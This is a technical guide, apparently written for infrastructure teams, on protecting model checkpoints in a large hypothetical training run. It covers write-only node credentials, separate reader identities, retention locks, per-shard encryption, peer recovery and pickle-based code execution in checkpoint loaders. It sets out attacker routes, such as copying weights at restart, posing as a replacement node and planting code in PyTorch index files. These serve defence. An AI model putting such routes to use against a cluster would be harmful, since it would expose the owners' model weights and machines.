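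Software that finishes a checkpoint by renaming a whole folder would have to copy every object and then delete the originals. In the hypothetical run, that would mean copying 16,384 objects, 12 TB in all. Alluxio's *Checkpointing for Large Scale AI Training*, a guide from a company that sells storage caching, says that renaming doubles the I/O needed to finish a checkpoint. That would apply to such software, but it is too strong for PyTorch's S3 connector, which copies only the index. AWS's *Copying, moving, and renaming objects* says that objects larger than 5 GB must be copied in several parts.

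Removing only the delete permission causes a more confusing failure. The connector copies the index to its final name, tries up to three times to delete the temporary one, and then raises an error. The checkpoint is complete, but the connector tells the training program that the save failed. Cloudera's *IAM Role Permissions for Working with S3* warns of a similar problem with Hadoop, a widely used data-processing system. Hadoop's S3 connector supports only read-only or full access, and with anything in between, a rename may copy some files and then fail.

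A team can make PyTorch's S3 connector write-only by replacing two of its functions, the one that checks for an old index and the one that writes the new index. The coordinator can build the index without reading the shards because the ranks send it the details over the cluster's network.

Orbax is harder to change because its leader reads the other nodes' metadata from storage to build the index. A team could give read permission only to the leader's pod, through its own service account. An attacker is much less likely to get into that one node than into at least one of the 2,048. But an attacker on that node could read everything the service account can read, and the permission has to move when the leader's node fails. Building the index on a separate machine would avoid both problems but would require custom code.

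**Finding the latest checkpoint.** A run under a writer identity can't search for the checkpoint it should resume from, so whatever launches the job has to supply the step number. Google's training code for JAX does this search by default, according to MaxText's *GCS bucket-based checkpointing*.

The program must also distinguish a missing checkpoint from a refused request. Sample code in AWS's *Tiered checkpointing* starts again from step zero when it finds no checkpoint. A program that treated "access denied" the same way would discard days of training without reporting an error. It might also overwrite the old checkpoints as it retrained, because PyTorch's file writer allows overwriting by default. According to a warning in the code, this default would change after version 2.5, but PyTorch's documentation from July 2026 still lists it.

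Programs usually upload large files in parts and then join them. According to AWS, starting an S3 upload, sending the parts and joining them require only write permission. The program must keep its own list of the parts it has sent. Google's compose operation, which joins existing objects into one, also requires read permission on those objects. Write-only workers on Google Cloud should use multipart upload instead, as Google's PyTorch connector does for checkpoints.

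The writer also shouldn't be able to list unfinished uploads. By default, S3 lets the identity that started an upload cancel it, and all 2,048 nodes of the hypothetical run share one identity. An attacker on one node who could list unfinished uploads might be able to cancel those of other nodes.

### Encrypted uploads that need permission to decrypt

Some companies encrypt their S3 buckets with keys they control through AWS's key service. To upload an object in one request, a node needs permission only to generate a data key. According to AWS, a node that uploads an object in parts also needs permission to decrypt, because S3 has to decrypt and read the parts before joining them.

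S3 does not return a checkpoint to a node without read permission, even if the node has permission to decrypt it. But if someone later grants the nodes read permission by mistake, encryption will not protect the checkpoints. Using a separate key for checkpoints at least keeps the nodes' decrypt permission from covering other data.

Uploading each file in one request avoids the problem. S3 accepts up to 5 GB that way, and a rank's shard in the hypothetical run is about 0.73 GB. After a network error, though, the worker must resend the whole file, which is one reason AWS recommends uploading files of 100 MB or more in parts. PyTorch can split a rank's data into one file per upload thread, so with eight threads each file would be about 92 MB if the data divided evenly. AWS's connector streams each file without giving its length in advance, so the team would probably have to write its own upload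 code.

### Moving deletion to a cleaner identity

A run that saves 12 TB every half hour has to delete old checkpoints, and training software often does this itself. AWS's sample code for Ray, for example, keeps three checkpoints. According to the same page, leaving out one setting makes Ray delete a checkpoint from S3 after reporting it. Denying nodes permission to delete objects protects checkpoints from that mistake as well as from an attacker.

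The administrator can leave checkpoint deletion to a cleaner, a program that runs outside the training nodes with permission to list and delete files but not to read or write them. The cleaner can recognise a complete checkpoint by the name of its commit marker, without opening any file. The team then has to turn off the training software's own clean-up, including Orbax's removal of incomplete checkpoints.

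A storage rule that deletes files after a certain age, such as three days, is simpler, but if no save succeeds for that long, it deletes the last good checkpoint, which can destroy the run. The cleaner should always keep the newest few complete checkpoints, whatever their age.

An attacker with a writer identity could try to make the cleaner delete real checkpoints by uploading false ones with valid-looking commit markers, so that the real ones seem out of date. A minimum age before deletion gives staff time to notice. They should also set a storage rule that cancels unfinished multipart uploads after a day or so, because S3 charges for the uploaded parts until someone completes or cancels the upload.

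### Policies that are write-only in name

*Limiting Access for a Training Job*, a guide from Tigris, a company that offers S3-compatible storage, gives a sample policy. Tigris describes the job's access to its output bucket as write-only, but the policy also lets the job read and list everything in that bucket. Tigris says a leaked key would expose only one dataset and the base models, but it would also expose every fine-tuned model in the output bucket.

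The sample has two other weaknesses. Its limits of a three-hour window and one network address apply only to the output bucket, so a stolen key could still read the dataset and base models from anywhere at any time. The sample also lets the job change the access list on each output object. On S3, that permission can make an object public unless the bucket's settings prevent it, so an attacker could use it to read output even without read permission.

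Google's Storage Object Creator role, by contrast, is write-only and doesn't allow replacing objects. The obstacle there is the usual software, since Google's connector is designed to list and read objects as well.

Splitting reads from writes does not help if both use the same credential. Alibaba Cloud's *Best practice for OSS read/write splitting* sets up one volume for reading training data and another for writing checkpoints. The split is meant to improve speed, and both volumes in the example use the same access key. A thief with that key could use all of its permissions in both places, including reading the checkpoints.

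On S3, a strictly write-only policy allows only s3:PutObject on the run's own path. It does not allow reading, listing, deleting or changing access lists.

### Protecting earlier checkpoints from the writer

On S3, a writer that can't read or delete can still overwrite every checkpoint in the path it can write to. Three measures can prevent this or make the damage reversible.

The If-None-Match header stops a write from replacing an existing checkpoint, but an attacker can leave it out unless the bucket requires it. Since November 2024, administrators have been able to require it through a bucket's policy, according to AWS's *Amazon S3 now supports enforcement of conditional write operations* (2024). AWS's *Enforce conditional writes on Amazon S3 buckets* explains that the policy must exempt the request that starts a multipart upload, because the condition applies later, when S3 joins the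 parts. In its source code, AWS's PyTorch connector does not set the header for uploads or for the copy it uses to rename the index, so both would fail under this policy until the team changed the code.

This rule takes no extra storage, but it complicates restarts. Suppose the run fails halfway through saving step 41,000, restarts from step 40,000 and reaches step 41,000 again. The files from the first attempt are still there, so S3 rejects the new ones. Including an attempt number in the path, such as "run-7/attempt-2/step-41000/", avoids the conflict.

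An attacker could also create files under the names that future checkpoints will use, and S3 would then reject the real ones. Limiting each node to its own folder confines the attacker to that node's files. One missing shard still makes a checkpoint unusable, so the team also needs the alarm for late commit markers.

**Keeping old versions.** With versioning turned on, S3 keeps the old version of an object when someone overwrites it, and only hides the object when someone deletes it. AWS's *Amazon S3 Connector for PyTorch* recommends versioning as protection against mistakes such as two hosts writing to the same path. The writer must not have permission to delete old versions. A program that requests an object by name still gets the newest version, which could be the attacker's.

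A retention lock stops anyone from deleting a version until a set date. On S3, the strictest form applies even to the account's administrators. On Google Cloud, a retention policy also prevents anyone from replacing the object. A lock would have blocked the deletions that the Codefinger attackers scheduled.

Versions and locks cost money because deleting a checkpoint no longer frees the space at once. Alluxio gives a price of about $23 per terabyte per month for standard S3 storage, so one 12 TB checkpoint costs about $276 a month. The hypothetical run saves 48 checkpoints a day, or 576 TB:

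| What the bucket must keep | Data held | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|
| Every checkpoint for 1 day | 576 TB | $13,000 |
| Every checkpoint for 7 days | 4.0 PB | $93,000 |
| Every checkpoint for 30 days | 17.3 PB | $397,000 |
| Every checkpoint for 1 day, and one from every four hours for 7 days | 1.0 PB | $23,000 |

The last option is probably enough for most runs. With it, a run loses at most four hours of work if an attacker's changes go unnoticed for several days, and it costs a quarter as much as keeping everything for a week. Even the $93,000 is small beside the cost of the GPUs, which is about $24 million a month for 16,384 GPUs at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour.

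A long lock also makes it expensive to clean up after an attack. A compromised node writing useless data at 100 Gbit/s could add 1.08 PB a day, and each day's data would cost about $25,000 a month to store until the lock expired. The administrator should set the lock period on the bucket and not let the writer choose it.

These measures may not be available on the fastest storage. S3 Express doesn't support versioning, and the bucket policies that enforce conditional writes are for general-purpose buckets. S3 Express costs about $110 per terabyte per month, according to Alluxio. A team that saves checkpoints to S3 Express should copy some of them to a protected bucket.

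Google Cloud advises customers to disable versioning, retention locks and soft delete (which keeps deleted objects for a while) on buckets where its PyTorch connector creates temporary joined files, because those files would otherwise add to the bill. Since the connector uses the files for training data, the team can keep that data in one bucket and store checkpoints in another that has the protections on.

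### Encrypting each shard to a public key

Even if the nodes can only write to the bucket, credentials that can read it, such as an evaluation job's, may leak. To protect against this, the nodes can encrypt each checkpoint before uploading it. The people who run the restore system create a key pair. Every node can hold the public key, because it can only encrypt. The private key, which decrypts, never goes to the nodes.

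1. Each rank generates a random key for its shard.
2. The rank encrypts the shard with that key, using a fast cipher such as AES-GCM.
3. The rank encrypts the shard's key with the public key and stores the result next to the shard.
4. The rank erases the shard's key from memory when the upload ends.

The rank needs two kinds of encryption because public-key methods are slow and handle only short messages. Without the private key, anyone who copies the files gets 12 TB of unreadable data. An attacker who takes over a node can read its current state from memory but cannot decrypt the shards it saved earlier.

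Giving each rank its own key prevents a compromised node from decrypting the whole 12 TB checkpoint, which it could do under the simpler scheme where the coordinator creates one key and sends it to every rank. With separate keys, however, a restore has to decrypt 16,384 of them. One key per node would reduce that to 2,048 without exposing more to an attacker, since root on a node gives access to all eight ranks anyway.

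PyTorch has an experimental feature that could do the encryption. It runs each piece of data through an extra program before storing it, and records in the index which program to reverse when loading. Because it handles each piece separately, a rank that resumes with a different layout can fetch and decrypt only the pieces it needs.

But in PyTorch's source code, the option to save in the safetensors format writes the model's data straight to the file, bypassing the extra program. A team that turned on both the program and this option would store its weights unencrypted. The index also bypasses the program, so anyone who can read it can learn the names and sizes of the model's layers.

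There appears to be no published benchmark of this design on a large training run, but the overhead should be small. If one processor core encrypts 2 GB a second, a modest assumption for a server with built-in AES instructions, a rank's 0.73 GB takes about 0.4 seconds. The encryption runs in the background while the GPUs keep training, and the delay would be hard to notice in an upload that takes minutes. Encrypting in 1 MB blocks, with 28 extra bytes per block, would add about 0.3 GB to a 12 TB checkpoint.

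Encryption also helps when a library requires read access. If the files are unreadable without the private key, the administrator can leave the nodes' read permission in place instead of rewriting the library. But encryption is then the only barrier, and a mistake such as the safetensors one would expose the weights.

Losing the private key would make every checkpoint unreadable, so the team needs a secure backup of it. Encryption doesn't stop an attacker from deleting files. Because every node has the public key, a compromised node can also encrypt a false shard that looks genuine.

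### How many requests a save makes

Saving 12 TB in 64 MB parts takes 196,608 part uploads, because each rank's 0.73 GB file needs eleven full parts and one partly filled one. Starting and completing each file's upload adds two requests per rank, for a total of 229,376 requests per save.

S3 supports at least 3,500 write requests a second for each partition, a group of objects whose names begin the same way. A new Google Cloud bucket starts at about 1,000 writes a second and raises its limit as traffic grows. If every request counts against these limits, the minimum times are:

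| Upload method | Write requests | At 3,500 a second | At 1,000 a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 MB parts | 229,376 | 66 seconds | 229 seconds |
| 128 MB parts | 131,072 | 37 seconds | 131 seconds |
| 256 MB parts | 81,920 | 23 seconds | 82 seconds |
| One request per file | 16,384 | 5 seconds | 16 seconds |

With 64 MB parts and one partition, the request limit would make the save take longer than the 12 seconds needed to transfer the data at 1 TB/s. Finishing in 12 seconds would require spreading the files over at least six partitions. AWS's connector can do this by giving the ranks' files different prefixes, which reduces the "slow down" errors that S3 returns when requests arrive too fast. S3 Express handles hundreds of thousands of requests a second in one bucket without such prefixes, according to AWS re:Post.

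The extra prefixes can affect permissions. In AWS's examples, the connector puts the varying prefix before the checkpoint name, so one checkpoint's files no longer sit under a single path. An S3 policy can still cover them with a wildcard in the middle of the path, but a rule that matches only the beginning of a name cannot.

Gaffney and colleagues found that too many small requests can slow a save. They saved a 70-billion-parameter model from several identical copies at once, with each copy writing part of the data. The save took 57 seconds when a single copy did all the writing, 24 seconds with 8 copies, and 77 seconds with 32. The 32-copy save was slower because it split the same data into many more pieces, which most storage systems handle poorly.

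Write-only access hardly changes these figures. Dropping PyTorch's existence check removes 16,384 HEAD requests, about 7% of the total, and uploading the index under its final name removes a few more. The If-None-Match header adds no requests because it is part of one the node already sends. Encrypting the shards adds none either if each rank stores its encrypted key in the same file as its shard.

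## How to restore a run through a separate reader identity

A run whose nodes can only write checkpoints still has to load one after every interruption, so some identity must be able to read them. The nodes shouldn't hold that identity while they train.

Four designs keep read permission off the training nodes for most or all of the run. The table shows what an attacker on one training node of the hypothetical run could read under each design, if the run trains a single copy of the model.

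| Design | Who reads from the store | What one compromised node can read |
|---|---|---|
| Short-lived grant for one checkpoint | Every node, for a few minutes | 12 TB, including all the weights |
| Links to each rank's own shard | Every node, its own files only | 5.9 GB |
| Trusted reader machines | A few machines | 5.9 GB, which the readers send it |
| Recovery from memory and other nodes | Nobody, unless the copies in memory are lost | No stored checkpoints, but perhaps other nodes' shards |

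### How often large runs restart

The designs differ in how long a restart takes, which matters more the more often the run stops. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a recurring Meta training job on about 32,000 GPUs. For 100,000 GPUs they estimate one failure every 18 minutes. If each server has eight GPUs, that is almost three times the smaller job's rate per server, so the rate may not stay constant as clusters grow.

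The most detailed recent account is the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a language model from the company Reflection. It reports 103 recoveries in 21.9 days of training on 6,144 GPUs. The best-known older figure is from Meta's Llama 3 run, published in 2024, which stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026).

| Run | GPUs | Interruptions per day | Same rate on 16,384 GPUs |
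|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's recurring job | About 32,000 | 9 | 4.7 |
| Meta's estimate for a larger cluster | 100,000 | 80 | 13 |
| Beam | 6,144 | 4.7 | 12.5 |
| Llama 3 (2024) | 16,384 | 7.8 | 7.8 |

The hypothetical run can therefore expect to restart between about 5 and 13 times a day.

Loading the checkpoint is only part of each restart. In the Beam run, the median time from a failure to the first resumed step was 9.7 minutes. Detecting the failure, stopping the job and rescheduling it took 5.5 minutes, and starting the training software took the other 4.2. The GPUs then needed another 50 minutes to get back to 95% of their normal speed, so a typical restart took about an hour. One more minute of loading would lengthen the wait for the first step by about a tenth.

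### A short-lived grant for one checkpoint

In the simplest design, every node can read one checkpoint for a few minutes. The token broker, the program outside the training nodes that issues narrow credentials, controls the reader identity. If node 700 fails, the restart goes like this:

1. The scheduler replaces node 700 with a spare and tells the broker that run-7 needs to restart.
2. The broker lists the run's checkpoints and picks the newest one with a commit marker, say step 41,000.
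3. The broker requests a credential that can only read objects whose names begin with "run-7/step-41000/".
4. The scheduler starts the job with that credential and the step number.
5. Every rank reads the index and then its own data, as it would in an ordinary restart.
6. The credential expires, and the nodes go back to having only their writer identity.

Using a separate reader identity barely slows the restart, because all the nodes can share one credential and the broker makes only one request to the token service. The load time is limited by the store's bandwidth, not the nodes' links. If the store can send 1 TB/s, the 12 TB arrives in 12 seconds. If the run trains 16 copies of the model and each copy loads its own state, the store has to send 192 TB, which takes 192 seconds.

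The reader credential has to last through a slow restart. AWS says thousands of GPUs loading terabyte-sized checkpoints at once take 10 to 15 minutes, even from fast storage. A 15-minute credential, the shortest AWS allows for a role session, could expire before the slowest nodes finish, and the whole restart would fail. Small tests are a poor guide to how long the credential should last. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of a training run on 504 GPUs, describes a storage bottleneck that appeared at about 60 nodes and that tests on two to four nodes could not have predicted.

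The grant removes access to the other 99 checkpoints, but it protects the newest weights only between restarts. An attacker on a node can wait for the next restart, which comes within about five hours on average even at the lowest failure rate in the table. The attacker can then copy the weights in 320 seconds, well before the grant expires.

An attacker who doesn't want to wait can crash the training program on the node without damaging the machine. The scheduler may then restart the job on the same nodes, with a new grant for each. Operators could easily mistake these crashes for hardware faults, because real faults also cluster on a few machines. In the 504-GPU study, three of the 63 nodes accounted for more than half of the times operators excluded a node from a job. A sensible rule is to remove a node from the run after its second unexplained crash and inspect it before it returns.

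Encryption makes this design much stronger. If each node encrypts its shards before uploading them, the broker can hold the private key and give each node only the shard keys it needs. Every node can still download all 12 TB but can decrypt only its own part. The broker must then work out which keys each node needs, as it must when it gives out links.

### Links to each rank's own shard

The broker can give each rank a presigned link to each file it needs, instead of one credential for the whole checkpoint. If the run's layout hasn't changed, the broker signs 16,384 links to shards and one link to the index that all ranks can share. Signing a link takes a short calculation on the broker's own machine and no request to AWS.

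At a restart, the broker reads the index and the job's approved layout and matches files to ranks. Each node then requests its links, downloads 5.9 GB and starts training. The data still takes about 12 seconds to leave the store, so this design is as fast as using the shared credential.

An attacker on a node gains almost nothing from the links, because they lead to data that the node will hold in GPU memory anyway. But this is true only if the broker verifies which ranks the node runs. If it accepts whatever rank number a request contains, a compromised node can request all 16,384 links. The broker should instead check the request's Kubernetes token, which names the pod, and look up that pod's ranks in the scheduler's records.

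The main drawback is that a team has to write both a reader that accepts links and a broker that redoes the matching whenever the layout changes.

### A few trusted machines that read for everyone

The training nodes need no access to stored checkpoints at all if a few reader machines load the checkpoint and send each node its part over the cluster's network. The number of readers determines how long this takes:

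| Who reads the checkpoint | Time to read it | GPU-hours idle per restart | Share of the run lost at 4.7 restarts a day | Share lost at 13 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 reader | 960 seconds | 4,369 | 5.2% | 14% |
| 16 readers | 60 seconds | 273 | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| 80 readers or more | 12 seconds | 55 | 0.07% | 0.2% |
| All 2,048 nodes, one copy of the model | 12 seconds | 55 | 0.07% | 0.2% |
| All 2,048 nodes, 16 copies of the model | 192 seconds | 874 | 1.0% | 2.9% |

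The times assume 100 Gbit/s for each reader and 1 TB/s for the store. Beyond 80 readers, the store's bandwidth is the limit, so adding readers doesn't speed up the restore.

One reader is too slow. Each minute of reading idles all 16,384 GPUs and wastes about 273 GPU-hours. With 16 readers, the waste over 30 days is about 38,500 GPU-hours at the lower failure rate and 107,000 at the higher one. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, that is $77,000 to $213,000 out of a monthly bill of about $24 million.

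The readers also need time to pass the data on. Each of the 16 holds 750 GB. In the Beam cluster, the network between racks carries 400 Gbit/s for each GPU, or 400 GB/s for a node with eight. A reader with that connection could send its share in about two seconds. An ordinary machine with a 100 Gbit/s link would need 60 seconds, but it can forward data while it is still reading, so reading and sending together would take little more than a minute.

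Using readers can save time when a run trains several copies of the model, because the store sends the checkpoint once and the cluster's network distributes it to the copies. With 16 copies, loading takes about 60 seconds through 16 readers, compared with 192 seconds for direct loading.

AWS recommends this pattern for speed and doesn't mention security. In its example, 500 nodes train 125 copies of a 100-billion-parameter model, and each copy needs the same 1 TB checkpoint. Loading all the copies in two minutes requires 8.3 Tbit/s from the store if every node reads for itself, but only 67 Gbit/s if four leader nodes read one copy and broadcast it to the other 496.

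AWS's sample code does not match this description. It selects the first node of every copy as a leader, so 125 nodes read from storage instead of four, and a team using it would have to give all 125 permission to read. The code also broadcasts among the 32 GPUs that share one copy of the model, although those GPUs need different pieces. A team would have to group the GPUs that hold the same piece in each copy.

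Fewer readers mean fewer machines an attacker could use to reach the store. If each node has a 1-in-10,000 chance of being compromised, as assumed earlier, the chance that at least one of 16 readers is compromised is 0.16%, compared with 18.5% for at least one of 2,048 nodes. Readers that don't train can be safer still, because they don't need to open training data or run the researchers' code. They don't need GPUs either, but they must be connected to the cluster's network.

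Spare nodes are already in the cluster, but running the reader on one is risky if the node also runs other jobs. In the Beam cluster, two of the 18 nodes in each rack are warm spares, and they run lower-priority jobs while they wait. A reader on one of these nodes would share it with other people's code, and anyone who gained root through that code could read every checkpoint that the reader can.

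### Recovery from memory and from other nodes

Most failures affect one node, and the other 2,047 still have their parts of the model, so a run can often recover without reading from the object store.

With Google Cloud's checkpointing add-on, each node saves checkpoints to a disk in its own memory. A program on the node called the Replicator copies them to other nodes and uploads periodic backups to the object store. At a restart, the training program restores from the node's own copy if it survives. The spare that replaced node 700 has no copy, so it gets one from another node. The training program restores from the bucket when no copy is left in the cluster.

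This can take a lot of memory. For GPU clusters that copy each node's data to one other node, Google Cloud recommends reserving memory equal to 6.6 times the size of the local checkpoint. In the hypothetical run, that is about 39 GB per node with a single copy of the model, or about 620 GB per node if every node holds 94 GB of state.

Amazon's HyperPod has a similar feature called managed tiered checkpointing. Each node keeps its checkpoints in memory, and the software copies them to adjacent nodes over the fast network, according to AWS's *Accelerate your model training with managed tiered checkpointing on Amazon SageMaker HyperPod* (2025). AWS has tested it on more than 15,000 GPUs, and saves finished within seconds. AWS's example saves to memory every 10 training steps and to S3 every 100.

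Memory copies save more time by reducing repeated work than by loading faster. If the hypothetical run uploads a checkpoint every 30 minutes and has no other copies, each failure wastes 15 minutes of training on average, or 4,096 GPU-hours. If it also saves to memory every 200 seconds, the average loss falls to 100 seconds, or 455 GPU-hours. The saving is more than ten times the 273 GPU-hours lost by using the 16 readers, so a team that adopts memory copies can use a slower, safer route to the object store and still save GPU time overall.

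HyperPod also offers recovery without any saved checkpoint, which AWS calls checkpointless training. The run keeps at least two full copies of the model and optimizer state on different groups of GPUs, and a recovering process copies what it lost from a healthy one. AWS's *Checkpointless training on Amazon SageMaker HyperPod* gives these recovery times:

| Cluster | Recovery from a stored checkpoint | Recovery from other GPUs |
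|---|---|---|
| 2,304 GPUs | 15 to 30 minutes | Under 2 minutes |
| 256 GPUs | 4 minutes 52 seconds | 47 seconds |
| 16 GPUs | 5 minutes 10 seconds | 50 seconds |

Avoiding the object store accounts for only part of the improvement. The method also keeps healthy processes running and the training data in memory, and it connects the GPUs to each other faster. AWS reports that clusters of more than 2,300 GPUs spent over 95% of their time on useful training. The extra copy uses about one checkpoint's worth of GPU memory across the cluster.

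Meta's researchers tested a related method on 98,000 GPUs, divided into 12 groups that each trained a full copy of the model. When one group failed, the other 11 carried on, and the failed group later fetched the current state from them. Restarting everything would have stopped the run for 10 minutes. With the new method, the whole run stopped for about three minutes in total. The researchers calculate that, with a failure every 18 minutes, the share of time spent on useful training would rise from 44% to 80%. Runs of this size can hardly rely on the object store for every recovery, since one extra minute per failure would take up more than 5% of the run's time.

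Every run needs the object store for some restores. Meta's method still writes a checkpoint to permanent storage every 100 steps, for use when the whole system restarts. A power failure or planned shutdown clears every node's memory, and a fault can take down neighboring machines together. During Beam's later reinforcement-learning stage, one fault took down several racks. If those racks included a node and all the neighbors that held its copies, the copies would be lost.

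It is unclear how often HyperPod's checkpointless method falls back to storage. AWS's *In-process recovery and checkpointless training* reserves a full restart of the job for catastrophic failures, such as several nodes failing at once. But its table of failure types prescribes a full restart whenever a single node must be permanently replaced. AWS's announcement, however, describes swapping in a warm spare without disruption. A team can test this on its own cluster by switching off one node and checking whether any rank then reads from S3.

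### What a compromised node can ask its neighbors for

When nodes recover from each other, read access depends on the cluster's network instead of the object store. A store checks identity and policy before it returns data, and it can log every request. A node that holds copies of its neighbors' shards needs its own access check. If nodes send shards to any machine that requests them, an attacker on one node can pose as a replacement and collect the whole model from the other 2,047.

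In such a theft, a node could receive the 4 TB of weights over the cluster's network in 10 seconds at 400 GB/s, compared with 320 seconds from the object store. The attacker would still have to get the data out of the cluster. But the store's logs would not show the theft, and the weights would be more recent than those in any stored checkpoint. The attacker would not be able to read older checkpoints.

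None of the systems' published descriptions appears to explain how one node proves to another that it may have a shard. The gaps differ:

- **Google's add-on.** Google Cloud documents the agent's permissions on the bucket, but not how the Replicators recognize each other. The training program writes the Replicator's configuration file, which includes the node's own rank and can name the nodes that should receive its copies. An attacker who controls that program could write a false rank, and the guide does not mention any check against this.
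- **HyperPod's tiered checkpointing.** AWS's *Set up managed tiered checkpointing* describes the pod's permissions for S3. In the cluster's memory, a name that the training job supplies identifies its checkpoints. The guide doesn't explain what stops another job from using the same name.
- **HyperPod's checkpointless recovery.** HyperPod's software assigns each process its rank, and processes connect directly to each other on predetermined ports. AWS describes optional checksums, which detect damaged data but don't show who sent or requested it.
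- **Meta's method.** A recovering GPU fetches its state from healthy nodes over HTTP. Salpekar and colleagues describe how the system spreads the load but no authentication.

These systems may have checks that their developers haven't described, so an administrator should test for them. The administrator can use a pod that belongs to another job to request a shard, then repeat the request from a training pod that claims the wrong rank, and see whether the node sends the shard in either case.

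HyperPod's restore software reads the cluster's memory first and falls back to S3 only if necessary, according to AWS. But the policy AWS suggests for the training pods lets them read, list, write and delete in the entire bucket at all times. Recovery from memory makes that access rarely necessary, so the administrator can replace it with a writer identity and a read grant from the broker for the occasional full restart. As with ordinary saves, the software may need changes to work without read permission.

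Teams that run their own recovery system can limit the exposure with network rules that stop other jobs' pods from reaching the ports that serve shards. Nodes can also require each pod to present a certificate from the scheduler that lists the pod's ranks. This is easier over HTTP than over the specialized network that links the GPUs.

A better arrangement is for nodes to send data only when the scheduler tells them to. If node 700 fails, the scheduler tells a node that has a copy of its shard to send that copy to the spare. Nodes ignore one another's requests, so a compromised node can't get data by requesting it from other nodes.

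Encryption can also protect the copies stored on neighboring nodes. Each node can encrypt the copies it sends out with a key it shares only with the broker, which gives the key to the node's replacement. A node that stores two neighbors' shards then can't read them. With a cipher that handles 2 GB a second per core, eight cores would decrypt 5.9 GB in about 0.4 seconds. None of the vendors' guides describes this, so a team would have to build it, and recovery from memory would then depend on the broker too.

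Some systems have copied shards to neighbors through a remote login. For example, AWS's sample code for checkpoints on local disks uses the file-copying tool rsync to send one node's checkpoint to a partner node. As AWS uses it, rsync normally logs in to the partner over SSH, so the node needs a credential that the partner accepts. An attacker could use the same credential to run commands on the partner unless the partner restricts it to receiving files.

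### Who holds the reader identity

The team that runs the cluster should control the reader identity, not the researchers who launch training jobs. If a job's own service account can request read access, an attacker who takes over one of its pods can request it too. Only the scheduler should be able to start a restore, and the broker should refuse the request unless the run has stopped. A person should have to approve loading any checkpoint other than the newest complete one, for example to retrain from last week's.

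The broker and any dedicated readers should have their own machines. If possible, the broker should run in a different Kubernetes cluster and cloud account from the training job. At Hugging Face, one stolen credential gave OpenAI's agents administrative rights across clusters. An attacker with such rights over the training cluster could take the reader identity if the broker ran there or kept its keys in a Kubernetes secret there. Dedicated readers must be on the training network, so they should accept no logins from training nodes and run nothing except the restore software.

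If the reader identity stops working, training continues and the nodes keep saving under the writer identity. Recovery from memory also still works if it doesn't depend on the broker. But a run that needs to restore from the object store has to wait, and each hour of waiting idles 16,384 GPUs, which costs about $33,000 at the assumed price. If every interruption needed the store, a one-hour broker outage would have an 18% chance of delaying a restart at 4.7 interruptions a day and a 42% chance at 13.

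Running two brokers in different zones keeps restores working through most outages. For the rest, the team needs an emergency role that can read one run's checkpoints. Unlocking the role should take two people, and any use of it should set off an alarm. The team should practice using it before the run begins, because engineers under pressure to restart 16,384 idle GPUs may otherwise give the training nodes permanent read access to the bucket.

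Dedicated readers can also prepare for an outage by downloading each checkpoint as soon as its commit marker appears. Each of the 16 readers would then hold 750 GB, and the run could restart even if the broker or the store were down. The restart would also be about a minute faster. However, the 16 machines would always hold a complete, recent copy of the model, and an attacker who got into all of them would have it without sending any requests to the store.

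## How to load checkpoints that a compromised worker may have written

A separate reader identity protects checkpoints from theft, but whoever restores a run still has to open files that the training nodes wrote. If an attacker controlled one of those nodes, its files may contain altered weights, or code that runs on every machine that loads them. An attacker with only write permission can therefore spread the compromise from one node to the whole cluster.

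### How a checkpoint can run code

Many checkpoint formats use pickle, Python's built-in way of saving objects to a file. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the objects, which Python follows as it loads the file. The instructions can call almost any function on the machine, so whoever wrote the file can run commands on the machine that loads it.

HyperPod's tiered checkpointing uses pickle to load checkpoints from S3. AWS's *Security considerations for managed tiered checkpointing* warns that the bucket therefore "becomes part of your cluster's trust boundary", and that an unauthorized user with write access could plant data that runs code. AWS advises limiting access to users and roles associated with the training cluster. This keeps outsiders away but doesn't stop a compromised node, which already holds one of those roles.

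Suppose an attacker on node 700 of the hypothetical run plants code in a checkpoint, and operators later replace the node. At the next restart, all 16,384 ranks load the checkpoint and run the code, which gives the attacker control of every node, including the replacement. If dedicated reader machines unpickle the files, the attacker also gains control of those machines and access to every checkpoint they can read. If operators discover the break-in three days later, they can't trust any of the 144 checkpoints saved since it happened.

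Nodes in the same job are also exposed to each other during training, because ranks exchange Python objects that PyTorch pickles. PyTorch 2.14, released in September, added an option to receive these objects in a restricted mode (PyTorch, 2026). A team that secures its checkpoints should turn on this option too, or an attacker may be able to reach the other nodes without waiting for a restart.

### What PyTorch restricts

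PyTorch's restricted loading mode, weights_only, rebuilds only tensors (arrays of numbers) and simple values, and blocks imports of other code. In *BC-Breaking Change*, PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki announced that this mode would become the default for PyTorch's main loading function. Checkpoints of plain tensors would load as before, but files containing whole model objects would fail to load, and users would have to approve some other types by name.

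Researchers have found ways around the mode. OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes a flaw that let a malicious file run code even with the restriction on. In January 2026, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2286* (2026) described another, in which a malicious checkpoint could corrupt memory and potentially run code. PyTorch 2.10.0 fixes this second flaw. Teams often avoid changing software during a long run, so a run that started on an older version may stay vulnerable for weeks.

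Distributed Checkpoint, PyTorch's checkpoint library, uses the restricted mode for only part of what it loads:

| Part of the checkpoint | Which ranks read it | How PyTorch loads it |
|---|---|---|
| Tensors | Those that need the data | Restricted mode |
| Other values, such as settings | Those that need the data | Depends on the loading code |
| The index, ".metadata" | Every rank | Unrestricted pickle |

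PyTorch 2.7's source code reads the index with ordinary pickle. An anonymous report on Hugging Face, *PyTorch DCP Metadata Pickle Deserialization RCE*, found the same in version 2.12.0. Teams on a newer version can check whether `read_metadata` still calls `pickle.load`. A sample loader in PyTorch's documentation turns off the restricted mode for values other than tensors, so teams that copied it should check their own code too.

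The index is the most valuable file for an attacker to replace because it is a single small object that every rank reads. Only the coordinator needs to write it, but under a shared writer identity any of the 2,048 nodes can. If only the coordinator has permission to write the index, an attacker has to compromise that one node to replace it.

### Formats that hold only numbers

The best way to stop a checkpoint from running code is to store nothing that a loader could execute. The safetensors format, for example, consists of a header with the name, type and position of each tensor, followed by the raw numbers.

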